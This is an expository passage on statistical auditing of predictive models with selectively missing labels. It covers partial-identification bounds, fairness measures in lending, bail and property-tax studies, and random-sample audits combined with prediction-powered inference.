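Sometimes an auditor knows which way selection works but not how strongly. If owners tend to renovate before selling, the auditor might assume that in each district the model overvalued unsold homes at least as often as sold ones. This monotonicity assumption raises the lower bound of the citywide range from 3.8% to 28% and leaves the upper bound at 83.8%. Also limiting the unsold rate to one and a half times the sold rate narrows the range to between 28% and 40.1%.

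A similar assumption can replace random assignment. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, by Manski and Pepper, points out that people often dispute the claim that groups have the same average outcome. The weaker monotone version requires only that the average never falls, or never rises, from one group to the next. If a court sends its riskier defendants to stricter judges, the auditor can assume that a more lenient judge's defendants are no riskier than a stricter judge's. The table gives the possible misconduct rates if the four judges heard equal numbers of cases.

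| Judge's release rate | No assumption | Lenient judges' defendants no riskier | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.2% to 47.2% | 16.2% to 47.2% | 16.2% to 26.2% |
| 70% | 9.8% to 39.8% | 16.2% to 39.8% | 16.2% to 26.2% |
| 80% | 12.8% to 32.8% | 16.2% to 32.8% | 16.2% to 26.2% |
| 90% | 16.2% to 26.2% | 16.2% to 26.2% | 16.2% to 26.2% |
| All defendants | 11.5% to 36.5% | 16.2% to 36.5% | 16.2% to 26.2% |

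The most lenient judge's defendants have a rate of at least 16.2%, so under the monotone assumption the other judges' defendants must too. The assumption does not lower the upper bound.

### Bounding a model's performance

Rambachan and colleagues extend these methods to most of the usual measures of a predictive model. For cases with recorded features X, let μ(X) be the outcome rate among labelled cases, π(X) the selection probability, and δ(X) the outcome rate among unlabelled cases minus the rate among labelled ones. Then:

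P(Y = 1 | X) = μ(X) + (1 − π(X)) × δ(X)

The auditor sets a lower and an upper limit on δ(X). Setting both to zero gives the assumption behind weighting, and setting them as wide as possible gives Manski's no-assumption bounds. Between these extremes, the auditor can limit the unlabelled rate to a multiple of μ(X), as in the city example. Many older methods instead limit how strongly unrecorded information affected selection. Rambachan and colleagues consider these limits harder to judge when people's decisions determined the selection, and show that they also imply limits on the outcome.

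Limits on the outcome then imply limits on the model's error. If an applicant's credit score is a predicted default probability s, the squared error is s² + (1 − 2s)Y, where Y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. The upper bound on error uses the highest default rate allowed when s is below 0.5, because more defaults then mean more error, and the lowest when s is above 0.5, because the effect reverses. Suppose the lender funds a third of the applicants with a score of 0.05, and 5% of those funded default. If unfunded applicants with that score are between one and two times as likely to default as funded ones, the overall default rate is between 5% and 8.3%, and the mean squared error is between 0.048 and 0.078.

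Calibration and positive predictive value can be bounded in the same way. Sensitivity is harder to bound because the missing labels also affect the total number of positive cases. An unlabelled positive case raises sensitivity if the model flagged it and lowers sensitivity if the model did not. The lowest possible sensitivity therefore comes from assuming the highest allowed outcome rate for unlabelled cases that the model did not flag and the lowest for those it did. Rambachan and colleagues calculate such bounds by linear programming and bound false positive rates and ROC curves similarly.

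The bound estimator fits μ and π on one part of the data and applies a doubly robust correction on another. In simulations with 5,000 cases and 500 features, it estimated the upper limit on each case's risk with 1.9% more error than an ideal method given the exact μ and π. Inserting the estimates of μ and π directly into the formula gave 18.4% more error than the ideal method.

The framework still requires overlap. If no riverside flat has sold, the auditor has no sold rate to multiply and must allow for any rate from 0% to 100% for the flats.

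### A bank's credit score

Rambachan and colleagues applied the framework to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers trained a credit score on funded loans and assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded features. They then varied the upper limit on how likely unfunded applicants were to default.

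| Measure | Equal default rates | Unfunded applicants possibly riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, as reported | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (up to 2 times as likely to default) |
| AUROC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (up to 1.5 times) |

The reported errors are probably the square roots of mean squared errors. With a 2% default rate, predicting that nobody will default gives a mean squared error of about 0.02, whose square root is 0.14.

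The assumption that unfunded applicants are never safer may be wrong. Some loans went unfunded because the applicant turned down the bank's offer, and the researchers suggest that some applicants had an offer from a competitor. Those people may have been safer than average, in which case the lower limit should be below 1 and the ranges should be wider.

The score's reported error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those above, a difference of 24%. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap only when unfunded applicants could be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Even then, the difference would disappear only if the missing defaults were mainly among higher-income applicants. The finding is therefore fairly robust, but it may be weak evidence about the score's quality. When defaults are rare, squared error mostly follows the default rate,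 so the error is probably higher for lower-income applicants because they default more often. The score ranked both groups about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.616 for lower incomes and 0.603 for higher ones.

The choice of assumption also affected who would get a loan. The researchers built a second score that allowed unfunded applicants to be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching between the scores would change the decision on 10.1% of applications.

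### When the only labels come from AI

Bounds are also useful when an AI model supplies all the labels and some of them are wrong. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study how to estimate the true share of positive items, such as toxic comments, from language models' yes-or-no answers. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Without further assumptions, the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Assuming that truly positive items get at least as many "yes" answers as negative ones doesn't narrow this range, because the answers could still be unrelated to the truth.

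Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. If the model answers "yes" for a share w of items, catches at least a share a of the true positives and clears at least a share b of the true negatives, then:

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ true share ≤ w / a

For example, suppose a judge model marks 30% of answers as wrong. If it correctly marks at least 80% of wrong answers and at least 90% of right ones, the true share of wrong answers is between 22% and 37.5%. These minimum accuracies must hold for the answers being audited, so the range could be misleading if they were measured only on answers that were easy to check.

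### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The main objection to such ranges is their width. According to Manski, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran had concluded that the resulting values were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data and credible assumptions establish, and that researchers should accept this instead of adding assumptions they can't defend. The city's range is 80 points wide because 80% of its homes have no sale price. A random audit of unsold homes would narrow it without any assumption about selection.

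The reply is right about what the width means, but an official may have to decide before more labels arrive. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose that revaluing the city is worthwhile if the model overvalued more than 25% of homes, and that the harm from a wrong decision grows in proportion to the distance from 25%. With a range of 3.8% to 83.8%, the worst possible mistake is 58.8 percentage points if the city is not revalued and 21.2 if it is, so the rule favours revaluing.

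With a range this wide, however, the sales have little effect on the decision. The rule amounts to comparing 25% with the middle of the range, 43.8%. If almost no homes had sold, the middle would be close to 50%, and the rule would favour revaluation whatever the few sales showed.

Wide bounds are less of a problem when the decision is between two models. Suppose a lender knows the outcomes of 700 of 1,000 applicants, and a new model makes 80 fewer errors on them than the old one. If the models disagree about only 50 of the other 300 applicants, the new model makes at least 30 fewer errors overall, whatever the missing outcomes are. This holds even though each model's error rate could still fall anywhere in a range 30 percentage points wide.

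*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies this reasoning to fairness as well as accuracy, without restricting how selection works. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and fairness by how similar the groups' rates of favourable decisions are. The paper provides a test of whether an existing algorithm could be among the best available for some possible set of missing labels. If not, the method constructs one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. Applications to real data were still in development as of the October 2026 draft.

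## Comparing errors between groups

Auditors often want to know whether a model makes more mistakes for one group than for another. When the groups' cases are labelled at different rates or for different reasons, the gap in error rates among labelled cases can be smaller or larger than the gap among all cases, or in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model flags patients who may have a disease, and two groups each contain 100 ill patients. Doctors test every ill patient in Group 1 but only half of those in Group 2.

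| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 100 |
| Tested | 100 | 50 |
| Tested and flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Untested and flagged | 0 | 10 |
| Sensitivity among tested patients | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity among all ill patients | 80% | 50% |

The model looks equally good for both groups because it catches 80% of the tested patients who are ill in each. But in Group 2 it misses 40 of the 50 untested patients who are ill, so its true sensitivity in that group is 50%. Verification bias affects only the Group 2 estimate.

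For each group, let u be the share of ill patients without a test, and let d be the model's sensitivity among tested ill patients minus its sensitivity among untested ones. Then:

Measured gap = true gap + u₁d₁ − u₂d₂

In the example, the true gap is 30 points, u₁ is zero and u₂d₂ is 0.5 × 60 = 30 points, so the measured gap is zero. In the next table, Group 1 stays at 80% and the results for Group 2 vary. Doctors still test half of the ill patients in Group 2. A positive gap means the model does better for Group 1.

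| Group 2, tested | Group 2, untested | Group 2, all | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 points | 30 points |
| 60% | 90% | 75% | 20 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | −10 points | 20 points |

The measured gap in error is right whenever the distortions in the two groups are equal. Testing both groups at the same rate doesn't guarantee this, because doctors may use different criteria to choose whom to test in each group.

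Weighting can recover the true figure if testing depends only on recorded information. Suppose doctors test 80% of flagged patients in Group 2 and 20% of the rest, whether or not they are ill. Each of the 40 tested ill patients the model flagged then represents 1.25 patients, and each of the 10 it missed represents 5. The weighted totals are 50 flagged and 50 missed, so sensitivity is 50%. The auditor must estimate testing rates separately for each group, because in Group 1 doctors test ill patients whether or not the model flags them.

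### Which fairness measures need labels

An auditor can compare groups by selection rate, the share of each group that a model flags or approves, without knowing the correct answers. This rate can be calculated from all cases ("selection" here refers to the model's decisions, not to which cases receive labels). Error rates and calibration require labels, and different kinds of label selection can distort each of them.

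| Measure | Needs labels? | When the labelled cases give the right figure without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | No | Not applicable, since the auditor can use all cases |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Yes | In each group, cases with the same true answer are equally likely to get a label whether or not the model flags them |
| Calibration and positive predictive value | Yes | In each group, cases with the same score are equally likely to get a label whatever the true answer |

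Selection rates are easy to measure but don't reveal errors. If one group is sicker than another, a model that flags both equally often may miss many more sick patients in the sicker group.

Correcting sensitivity also requires an estimate of how many untested patients are ill. If selection depends only on recorded features X, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, give a formula that uses estimated risks instead of the missing answers. For group g, it amounts to:

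Sensitivity = E[f(X) × μ(X) | g] / E[μ(X) | g]

Here f(X) is 1 if the model flags the case and 0 otherwise, and μ(X) is the estimated share of cases with features X that are positive. A patient with a 30% risk adds 0.3 to the number of ill patients and, if the model flagged that patient, 0.3 to the number caught. The auditor estimates μ from labelled cases, so the method needs overlap in every group. If risk differs between groups even when all other features are the same, X must include the group.

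### Fairness adjustments that fail outside the labelled cases

A lender might try to remove a disparity by setting a separate approval threshold for each group, so that the model approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. But the lender knows who was creditworthy only among people who got loans. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that this adjustment can leave the model unfair to the group that past decisions disadvantaged.

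Suppose loan officers approved nearly all creditworthy applicants in one group but only those with excellent scores in the other. The second group's successful borrowers then have higher scores than its creditworthy applicants in general. A threshold that 80% of those borrowers would pass may exclude far more than 20% of the group's creditworthy applicants. Kallus and Zhou call this a disparate benefit of the doubt.

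In one simulation, 100,000 loan applicants were split equally between two groups. Past approvals depended only on recorded features, and the credit score was exactly right for everyone. Even so, thresholds based on approved borrowers were always harsher on the disadvantaged group than thresholds based on all applicants. This happened because the mix of borrowers differed from the mix of applicants more in one group than in the other. Weighting the borrowers to represent all applicants corrected the problem.

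Kallus and Zhou also used records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon, as if police would use it to decide whom to stop. They then adjusted the model so that, among the recorded stops, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every group. To estimate the effect on the whole city, they weighted the stops to match the population by precinct and race.

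| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, recorded stops | Innocent people wrongly targeted, city estimate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

A stricter adjustment also equalised the share of weapon carriers the model missed. It made the city estimates more similar, but they still ranged from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people.

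The city figures are rough because the weights assume that, within each precinct and racial group, people police stopped resemble everyone else in all other features, including officers' recorded reasons for suspicion. That is doubtful, since officers choose people who look suspicious to them. The results show that equal error rates among recorded stops don't guarantee equal rates in the city, but they are weak evidence of the exact differences.

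### Disparities among equally accurate models

Models with the same overall accuracy can treat groups very differently. Coston and colleagues developed a method that finds the smallest and largest disparity between groups among all models of a given type whose error is close to that of an existing model. This is useful in American discrimination cases, where a company may defend a harmful policy as a business necessity. That defence is harder to sustain if another model is just as accurate and has a smaller disparity.

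The researchers tested the method on 7,414 loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from people who were new to the bank. Applications from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of the total but 19.7% of those funded. Because the bank had funded only 44.9% of the applications, they simulated funding decisions and defaults to have a known answer for every applicant.

Evaluating the models only on funded applicants understated the disparity for every method and overstated the AUROC of models trained only on funded loans. The disparity in this experiment was the difference in average predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions. Measuring it requires no labels, so a lender could avoid understating it by scoring all applicants.

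When the researchers filled in missing outcomes with estimated risks, their method found models with smaller disparities than the benchmarks and about the same accuracy. The simulated funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when loan officers use other information.

Coston and colleagues also examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They used data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and considered simple models that were based on age and number of prior offences and had a training error within 1% of COMPAS's. The table gives the average predicted risk for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants.

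| Defendants compared | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS has a larger gap than any of the simple models in all three comparisons. It can fall outside their range because it uses up to 137 features and is not one of the models considered. Every simple model still had a gap between Black and white defendants with the same outcome, so eliminating that gap might require a less accurate model or different features.

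The Broward County data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, and the researchers did not correct for this. If judges jailed Black and white defendants for different reasons, the gaps among all defendants could be larger or smaller than those in the table.

### Racial discrimination in bail decisions and algorithms

New York City judges' pretrial release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Some of this gap could reflect differences in defendants' risk of missing a hearing or being arrested again. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) therefore compared white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

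Comparing release rates for defendants with the same potential for misconduct requires only the total number who would commit misconduct if released, including those in jail. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 210 commit misconduct. If 350 of the 1,000 would commit misconduct if released, the judge released 210 out of 350, or 60%, of the defendants who would misbehave. The judge also released 490 out of 650, or about 75%, of those who wouldn't. Repeating the calculation for each race gives the rates to compare.

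Arnold and colleagues estimated the missing totals by extrapolating across judges who release different shares of defendants. On their most conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained after accounting for misconduct potential. Comparing defendants with similar charges and criminal records cut the 4.2 points by 0.7. But discrimination can affect bail through a defendant's criminal record, so adjusting for the record could hide some of the discrimination an auditor wants to measure.

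*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied the same approach to a model trained on released defendants. The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. The model did not use race, and the researchers set its threshold so that it recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
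|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct and model recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Model recommends release, among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. The gap among defendants who would not commit misconduct was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so an auditor who checked only those defendants could have missed the discrimination. Averaged over defendants who would and would not commit misconduct, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

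The disparity calculated only from released defendants was 1.2 points lower. The researchers conclude that selection caused little bias here. One likely reason is that judges released almost three-quarters of defendants, so relatively few outcomes were missing.

Correcting for selection can also make a model more accurate without making it fairer. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied a linear model with 12 inputs, such as prior convictions. It gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Training it to predict well for all defendants, instead of only released ones, reduced its mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the disparity.

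In a linear model, the disparity is a sum over the inputs:

Disparity = Σ Γₖβₖ

Γₖ is the racial difference in input k among defendants with the same misconduct potential, and βₖ is the model's weight on that input. For example, if Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and a conviction adds 0.2 to the score, this input adds 0.02 to the disparity. Arnold and colleagues subtracted the racial difference from each input before fitting the model. This removed the disparity by design, and the adjusted model's error was still 12.1% lower than the original model's. However, the adjustment uses each defendant's race, which the researchers warn could itself be illegal.

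### The racial gap in property tax

American homeowners under the same local governments should have the same average assessment ratio whatever their race. Avenancio-León and Howard (2021), in *The Assessment Gap*, found that the average ratio was 12.7% higher for Black owners than for white owners, and 9.8% higher for Black and Hispanic owners combined. This added $300 to $390 a year to the median Black or Hispanic homeowner's property tax.

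The study covers 6.9 million homes in 49 states, excluding California. It compares homes only within areas where every owner faced the same set of taxing bodies, so different tax rates or local services can't explain the gap.

Just over half of the gap was between neighbourhoods. Sale prices responded strongly to local conditions such as unemployment, while assessed values responded less. An assessor who applies one adjustment to a whole city sets values too high in unpopular neighbourhoods and too low in popular ones. Because of residential segregation, Black and Hispanic owners more often live where the values are too high.

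The rest of the gap was between owners in the same small neighbourhood. Assessors rarely know an owner's race, so Avenancio-León and Howard looked at appeals in Cook County, Illinois, from 2002 to 2015, comparing Black and white owners in the same neighbourhood and year.

| | Average for all owners | Difference for Black owners |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed in a given year | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower |
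| Won, among those who appealed | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Reduction in assessed value, among those who won | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

Together these differences widened the gap by about 0.2% a year. Over a typical 14 years of ownership, that would add up to roughly half of the gap within neighbourhoods. The calculation assumes that each year's effect lasts, and it comes from only one county.

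Avenancio-León and Howard also checked whether the gap was a by-product of regressive error. Comparing homes of similar size, age and features changed the gap by less than 0.2 points. This rules out regressive error from the buildings themselves as the explanation, but not regressive error from location. They chose not to adjust for actual prices because past discrimination has lowered prices in many Black neighbourhoods, so the adjustment could remove part of the racial gap.

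The main estimate uses only homes that sold, but two other results include unsold homes. The appeals analysis needs no sale prices, because an appeal changes a home's assessed value but not its market value. In slides about the study, Avenancio-León and Howard also tracked assessed values as homes changed hands between owners of different races, using about 55 million observations. The same home's assessed value grew 0.41 percentage points faster per year under a Black or Hispanic owner. For Black owners alone, the difference was 0.07 points and not significant at the 5% level.

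These results support the idea that unsold homes have a gap too, but they don't measure it. Without sale prices, an auditor can't rule out that the homes' market values also grew faster.

The gap may be larger among unsold homes. O'Hollaren (2025), in *Neighborhood Change, Housing Market Dynamics, and Racial Inequality in Property Taxes*, found larger racial gaps in areas with few sales than in areas with many, where the gaps for some groups were not statistically significant. A national sample of sales therefore probably gives too little weight to the places with the largest gaps.

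### Small groups and groups found by searching

Sensitivity is estimated only from labelled positive cases, so the estimate can be imprecise even for a fairly large group. If a group has ten ill patients with test results and the model flagged eight, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%. Finding no significant difference between that group and another would be poor evidence that the model is equally sensitive in both.

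Testing many groups makes it more likely that at least one will appear to differ by chance. If a model is equally accurate for 20 groups and the auditor tests each one separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Combining features quickly increases the number of groups, as ten districts, five age bands and two sexes make 100.

In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard estimated the gap between Black and white owners in 671 counties. Their county results show how to judge such a set of tests.

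| Result | Counties | Expected by chance if no county had a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ratios for Black owners, significant at 5% | 391 | About 17 |
| Lower ratios for Black owners, significant at 5% | 8 | About 17 |
| Not significant | 272 | About 637 |

Chance could easily explain the eight counties, though not the 391, so an auditor who picked one of the eight as an example of bias against white owners would need further evidence.

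If an auditor chooses the groups in advance, dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. For 20 groups, each test would need a p-value below 0.25%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Denne used to look for sales chasing across neighbourhoods, is less strict but allows a small proportion of the findings to be false. If the auditor instead searches the data for the group with the worst errors, it is safer to search one half of the labelled cases and test that group on the other half.

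These precautions guard against chance but not against selection.

### Inferred group membership and biased labels

Many datasets don't record race, so researchers have to get it from another source. Avenancio-León and Howard matched homes to mortgage records, which leaves out people who bought with cash. The matched homes sold for about 4% more than the others. To cover more places, O'Hollaren also used an algorithm that infers an owner's race from name and address.

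Mistakes in the inferred groups usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true gap in assessment ratios between Black and white owners is 12 points. If 80% of the owners the algorithm classifies as Black are Black, and 5% of those it classifies as white are Black, the measured gap is 12 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 9 points.

That calculation assumes that misclassified owners have the same average ratio as others of their race. An algorithm that uses addresses may break this assumption because it is more likely to misclassify Black owners who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, where over-assessment tends to be lower. The owners it correctly identifies as Black then have higher ratios than Black owners overall, which could make the measured gap too large.

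Labels can also be biased by group. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups commit an offence, but police arrest half of the offenders in one group and three-quarters in the other. The recorded offence rates are then 10% and 15%. A model that predicts those rates looks perfectly calibrated, yet it rates the second group as 50% riskier even though both groups offend at the same rate. Labelling more cases wouldn't help if the new labels also came from arrests.

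This affects the bail studies because their measure of misconduct includes new arrests. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could contribute to racial differences in measured risk. They take those differences as given and ask only whether bail decisions add to them, so their estimates can leave out discrimination before the hearing. In the 2024 paper, their adjusted model gave similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol.

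For property tax, the label is the sale price. If Black sellers got less than white sellers for equivalent homes, their assessment ratios would be too high even if assessors valued every home correctly. Avenancio-León and Howard tested this with homes that sold more than once, predicting each later price by updating the earlier one with a local price index. Relative to the predicted price, Black sellers received 2.2% more than white sellers in the same neighbourhood, and Black and Hispanic sellers combined received 3.3% more. If that premium reflects bargaining or market frictions, the true assessment gap is slightly larger than the reported one. If it reflects improvements to the homes, the sale prices are accurate and the gap needs no correction.

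## Labelling a random sample of the remaining cases

An auditor can narrow the ranges in the last section by drawing 100 of the imaginary city's 800 unsold homes at random and paying appraisers to value them. Suppose the appraisals show that the city's model overvalued 30 of the 100 by more than 10%. The rate among unsold homes is then about 30%, with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.09

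The citywide rate combines the 38 overvalued homes that sold with an estimated 240 that did not:

(38 + 0.30 × 800) / 1,000 = 27.8%

The uncertainty comes only from the unsold 80% of homes, so the margin for the city is 0.8 × 9, or about 7 percentage points.

| What the auditor uses | Citywide rate |
|---|---|
| 200 sales, with no assumptions | 3.8% to 83.8% |
| 200 sales and 100 appraisals, ignoring how the auditor chose the homes | 6.8% to 76.8% |
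| The same data, given that the auditor chose the homes at random | About 21% to 35% |

On their own, the 100 extra labels narrow the range by only 10 points. Most of the improvement comes from knowing that the auditor chose the homes at random, so another 100 sales would not have helped in the same way. Random selection does not depend on renovations, owners' debts or anything else missing from the records, so apart from chance the 100 homes have the same error rate as the other 700.

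The audit also tests the assumption behind weighting. Weighting implied that the model overvalued about 30% of unsold homes, and the appraisals are consistent with that estimate. But their margin of error is 9 percentage points, so they would probably not have revealed the difference if the true rate were 25% or 35%.

### Choosing the sample

For a rate p and a margin of error e, the number of labels needed is:

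n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The table assumes that p is 30%.

| Margin for the unsold homes | Margin for the city | Labels needed, very large population | Labels needed, 800 unsold homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8 points | 81 | 74 |
| 5 points | 4 points | 323 | 231 |
| 3 points | 2.4 points | 897 | 423 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels when the population is large. Beyond a certain point, population size has little effect on the margin, so 323 appraisals would also give a 5-point margin for 800,000 unsold homes.

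The auditor has to guess p before starting. Using 50% is cautious because it gives the largest sample. IAAO describes the same difficulty for assessment ratios, where the formula requires their spread in advance. It suggests taking the spread from the most recent study. If ratios have a standard deviation of 0.25, estimating their mean to within 0.05 takes about 96 appraisals.

Rare errors need larger samples. If appraisers found no overvalued homes among 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

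IAAO prefers stratified random sampling, in which the auditor draws separately from each type of property. If the true rates were 40% in District A and 10% in District B, drawing 68 homes from A and 32 from B would reduce the margin for the unsold homes only from 9.0 to 8.6 points. The more useful effect of stratifying is to prevent any district from getting very few appraisals by chance.

Stratifying also lets the auditor oversample a small group. Suppose 100 of the unsold homes are pre-1920 riverside flats. A simple random sample of 100 homes would include about 12 of these flats, too few to estimate the model's error on them with much precision. The auditor could instead draw 40 of these flats and 60 other homes.

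| | Flats | Other unsold homes |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 100 | 700 |
| Appraised | 40 | 60 |
| Overvalued | 20 | 15 |
| Homes each appraisal stands for | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Estimated overvalued homes | 50 | 175 |

The estimated rate for all unsold homes is 225 out of 800, or 28%. Without weights it would be 35 out of 100, which is too high because flats make up 40% of the sample but only an eighth of the homes. The margin for flats falls from about 28 points to 15, while the margin for all unsold homes rises from about 9 to 10. These weights are exact because the auditor set the selection probabilities, whereas the earlier weights for sold homes came from a model of who sells.

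### When an appraiser can't value a home

Some owners refuse to let an appraiser in, and some homes have problems, such as contaminated land, that make a reliable appraisal too expensive. IAAO advises planning for these losses from the sample and replacing such properties where possible.

Replacing owners who refuse keeps the sample size up but doesn't make the sample random. If a fifth of owners refuse and the auditor replaces them with owners who agree, the 100 appraisals represent only the 640 homes whose owners would cooperate. If 30% of those homes are overvalued, the rate for all 800 could be anywhere from 24% to 44%, depending on how many of the other 160 are overvalued, before allowing for sampling error. Owners who have let their homes decay may be less willing to show them, so refusals could well bias the estimate.

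The auditor should record every refusal, take replacements from the same stratum in a random order fixed beforehand, and seek some evidence about the homes where access was refused, such as an appraisal from the street. Replacing a refusal with whichever neighbour answers the door would bring back the selection that the audit was meant to avoid.

IAAO also advises replacing a sampled property whose value changes enough to move it into another stratum. An auditor can instead keep the property with the weight from its original stratum, since its chance of selection has not changed.

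### Keeping appraisals independent

An appraisal is useful as a label only if the model being audited had no influence on it. IAAO wants appraisers to work without seeing the assessor's values, worksheets or model, and wants supervisors to spot-check that they do.

An appraiser who knows the assessor's value may shift their own estimate towards it, even unconsciously, which IAAO calls independent value chasing. Suppose a home is worth $200,000 and the assessor values it at $240,000, a ratio of 1.20. If an appraiser sees that figure and settles on $220,000, the ratio falls to 1.09, and the home no longer counts as overvalued by more than 10%.

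If the assessor learns which homes are in the sample, they can also correct only those homes' values to match the appraisals. In that case, IAAO says the agency can use the assessor's values from before the corrections.

Appraisers also make mistakes, so IAAO recommends checking them by having them appraise some recently sold homes. The check works only if they don't know the sale prices. Suppose their appraisals average 5% below those prices. A home worth $200,000 would then typically be appraised at $190,000, and a model value of $212,000 would look 12% too high when it is 6% too high.

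The sold homes also help explain any difference between the two kinds of ratio. If the model looks worse against appraisals of unsold homes than against sale prices, the cause could be selection or errors in the appraisals. If the appraisals of the sold homes matched their sale prices, selection is the more likely cause. IAAO asks analysts to label the two kinds of ratio separately whenever they combine them, and to give the assessor a chance to dispute the appraisals once the values are final.

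### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

A second valuation model is much cheaper than appraisers and can value every unsold home. But if it works from the same records as the first model, it shares the errors those records cause, even if it uses a different statistical method, as IAAO advises.

Let v be the logarithm of a home's true value, c the error that both models make, and e₁ and e₂ the errors that each makes separately:

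City's model: a = v + c + e₁

Independent model: b = v + c + e₂

Subtracting b from a gives a − b = e₁ − e₂. The shared error cancels, so comparing the two models doesn't reveal it. For example, if a rotten roof cuts a home's value to $150,000 and neither model has a record of the roof, both may estimate $200,000.

Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for the shared error and 0.05 for each separate error.

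| | Standard deviation | Homes overvalued by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| City's model compared with true value | 0.21 | 32% |
| City's model compared with the independent model | 0.07 | 9% |

The comparison detects fewer than a third of the large overvaluations. It understates the spread of errors whenever the shared error varies more than the second model's separate error. Changing the statistical method reduces only the errors that come from the method, so someone still has to inspect the house to find a rotten roof.

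### Correcting cheap estimates with a few good labels

The second model is still useful if the auditor measures its errors on randomly chosen homes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. Let f be 1 if the independent model indicates that a home is overvalued by more than 10%, and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the appraisers' answer. With N unsold homes, of which the auditor has n appraised:

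Estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ))

The first term averages the independent model's estimates over all the unsold homes. The second is the average correction in the random sample. Suppose the model's estimated rate is 24% for all 800 unsold homes and 23% for the 100 audited homes, where the appraisers find 30%. The correction is 7 points, so the estimate for the unsold homes is 31%, and the citywide rate becomes 28.6%.

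The appraisals alone gave 30%. The extra percentage point is a correction because, by chance, apparent overvaluations made up a slightly smaller share of the audited homes than of all unsold homes.

Combining the two sources also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the appraisers and the independent model disagree about 13 of the 100 homes, with 10 overvaluations that the model missed and 3 that it wrongly reported. For yes-or-no answers, a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that the variance of the correction for a single home is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average correction:

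0.13 − 0.07² = 0.125

The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.125 / 100), or 6.9 points instead of 9. Appraisals alone would need about 168 homes to do as well. (If the 800 homes were themselves a sample from a larger population, the variance of f divided by 800 would be added under the square root.)

A bad model can make the estimate less precise. If f were a coin toss, the margin would grow to about 13 points, and the auditor would do better to ignore f. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies f by a weight λ in both terms. Setting λ to 0 uses only the appraisals, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For an average like this one, the best λ is close to the covariance of f and Y divided by the variance of f. In the example, that is 0.74, which gives an estimate of 30.7% and a margin of 6.6 points.

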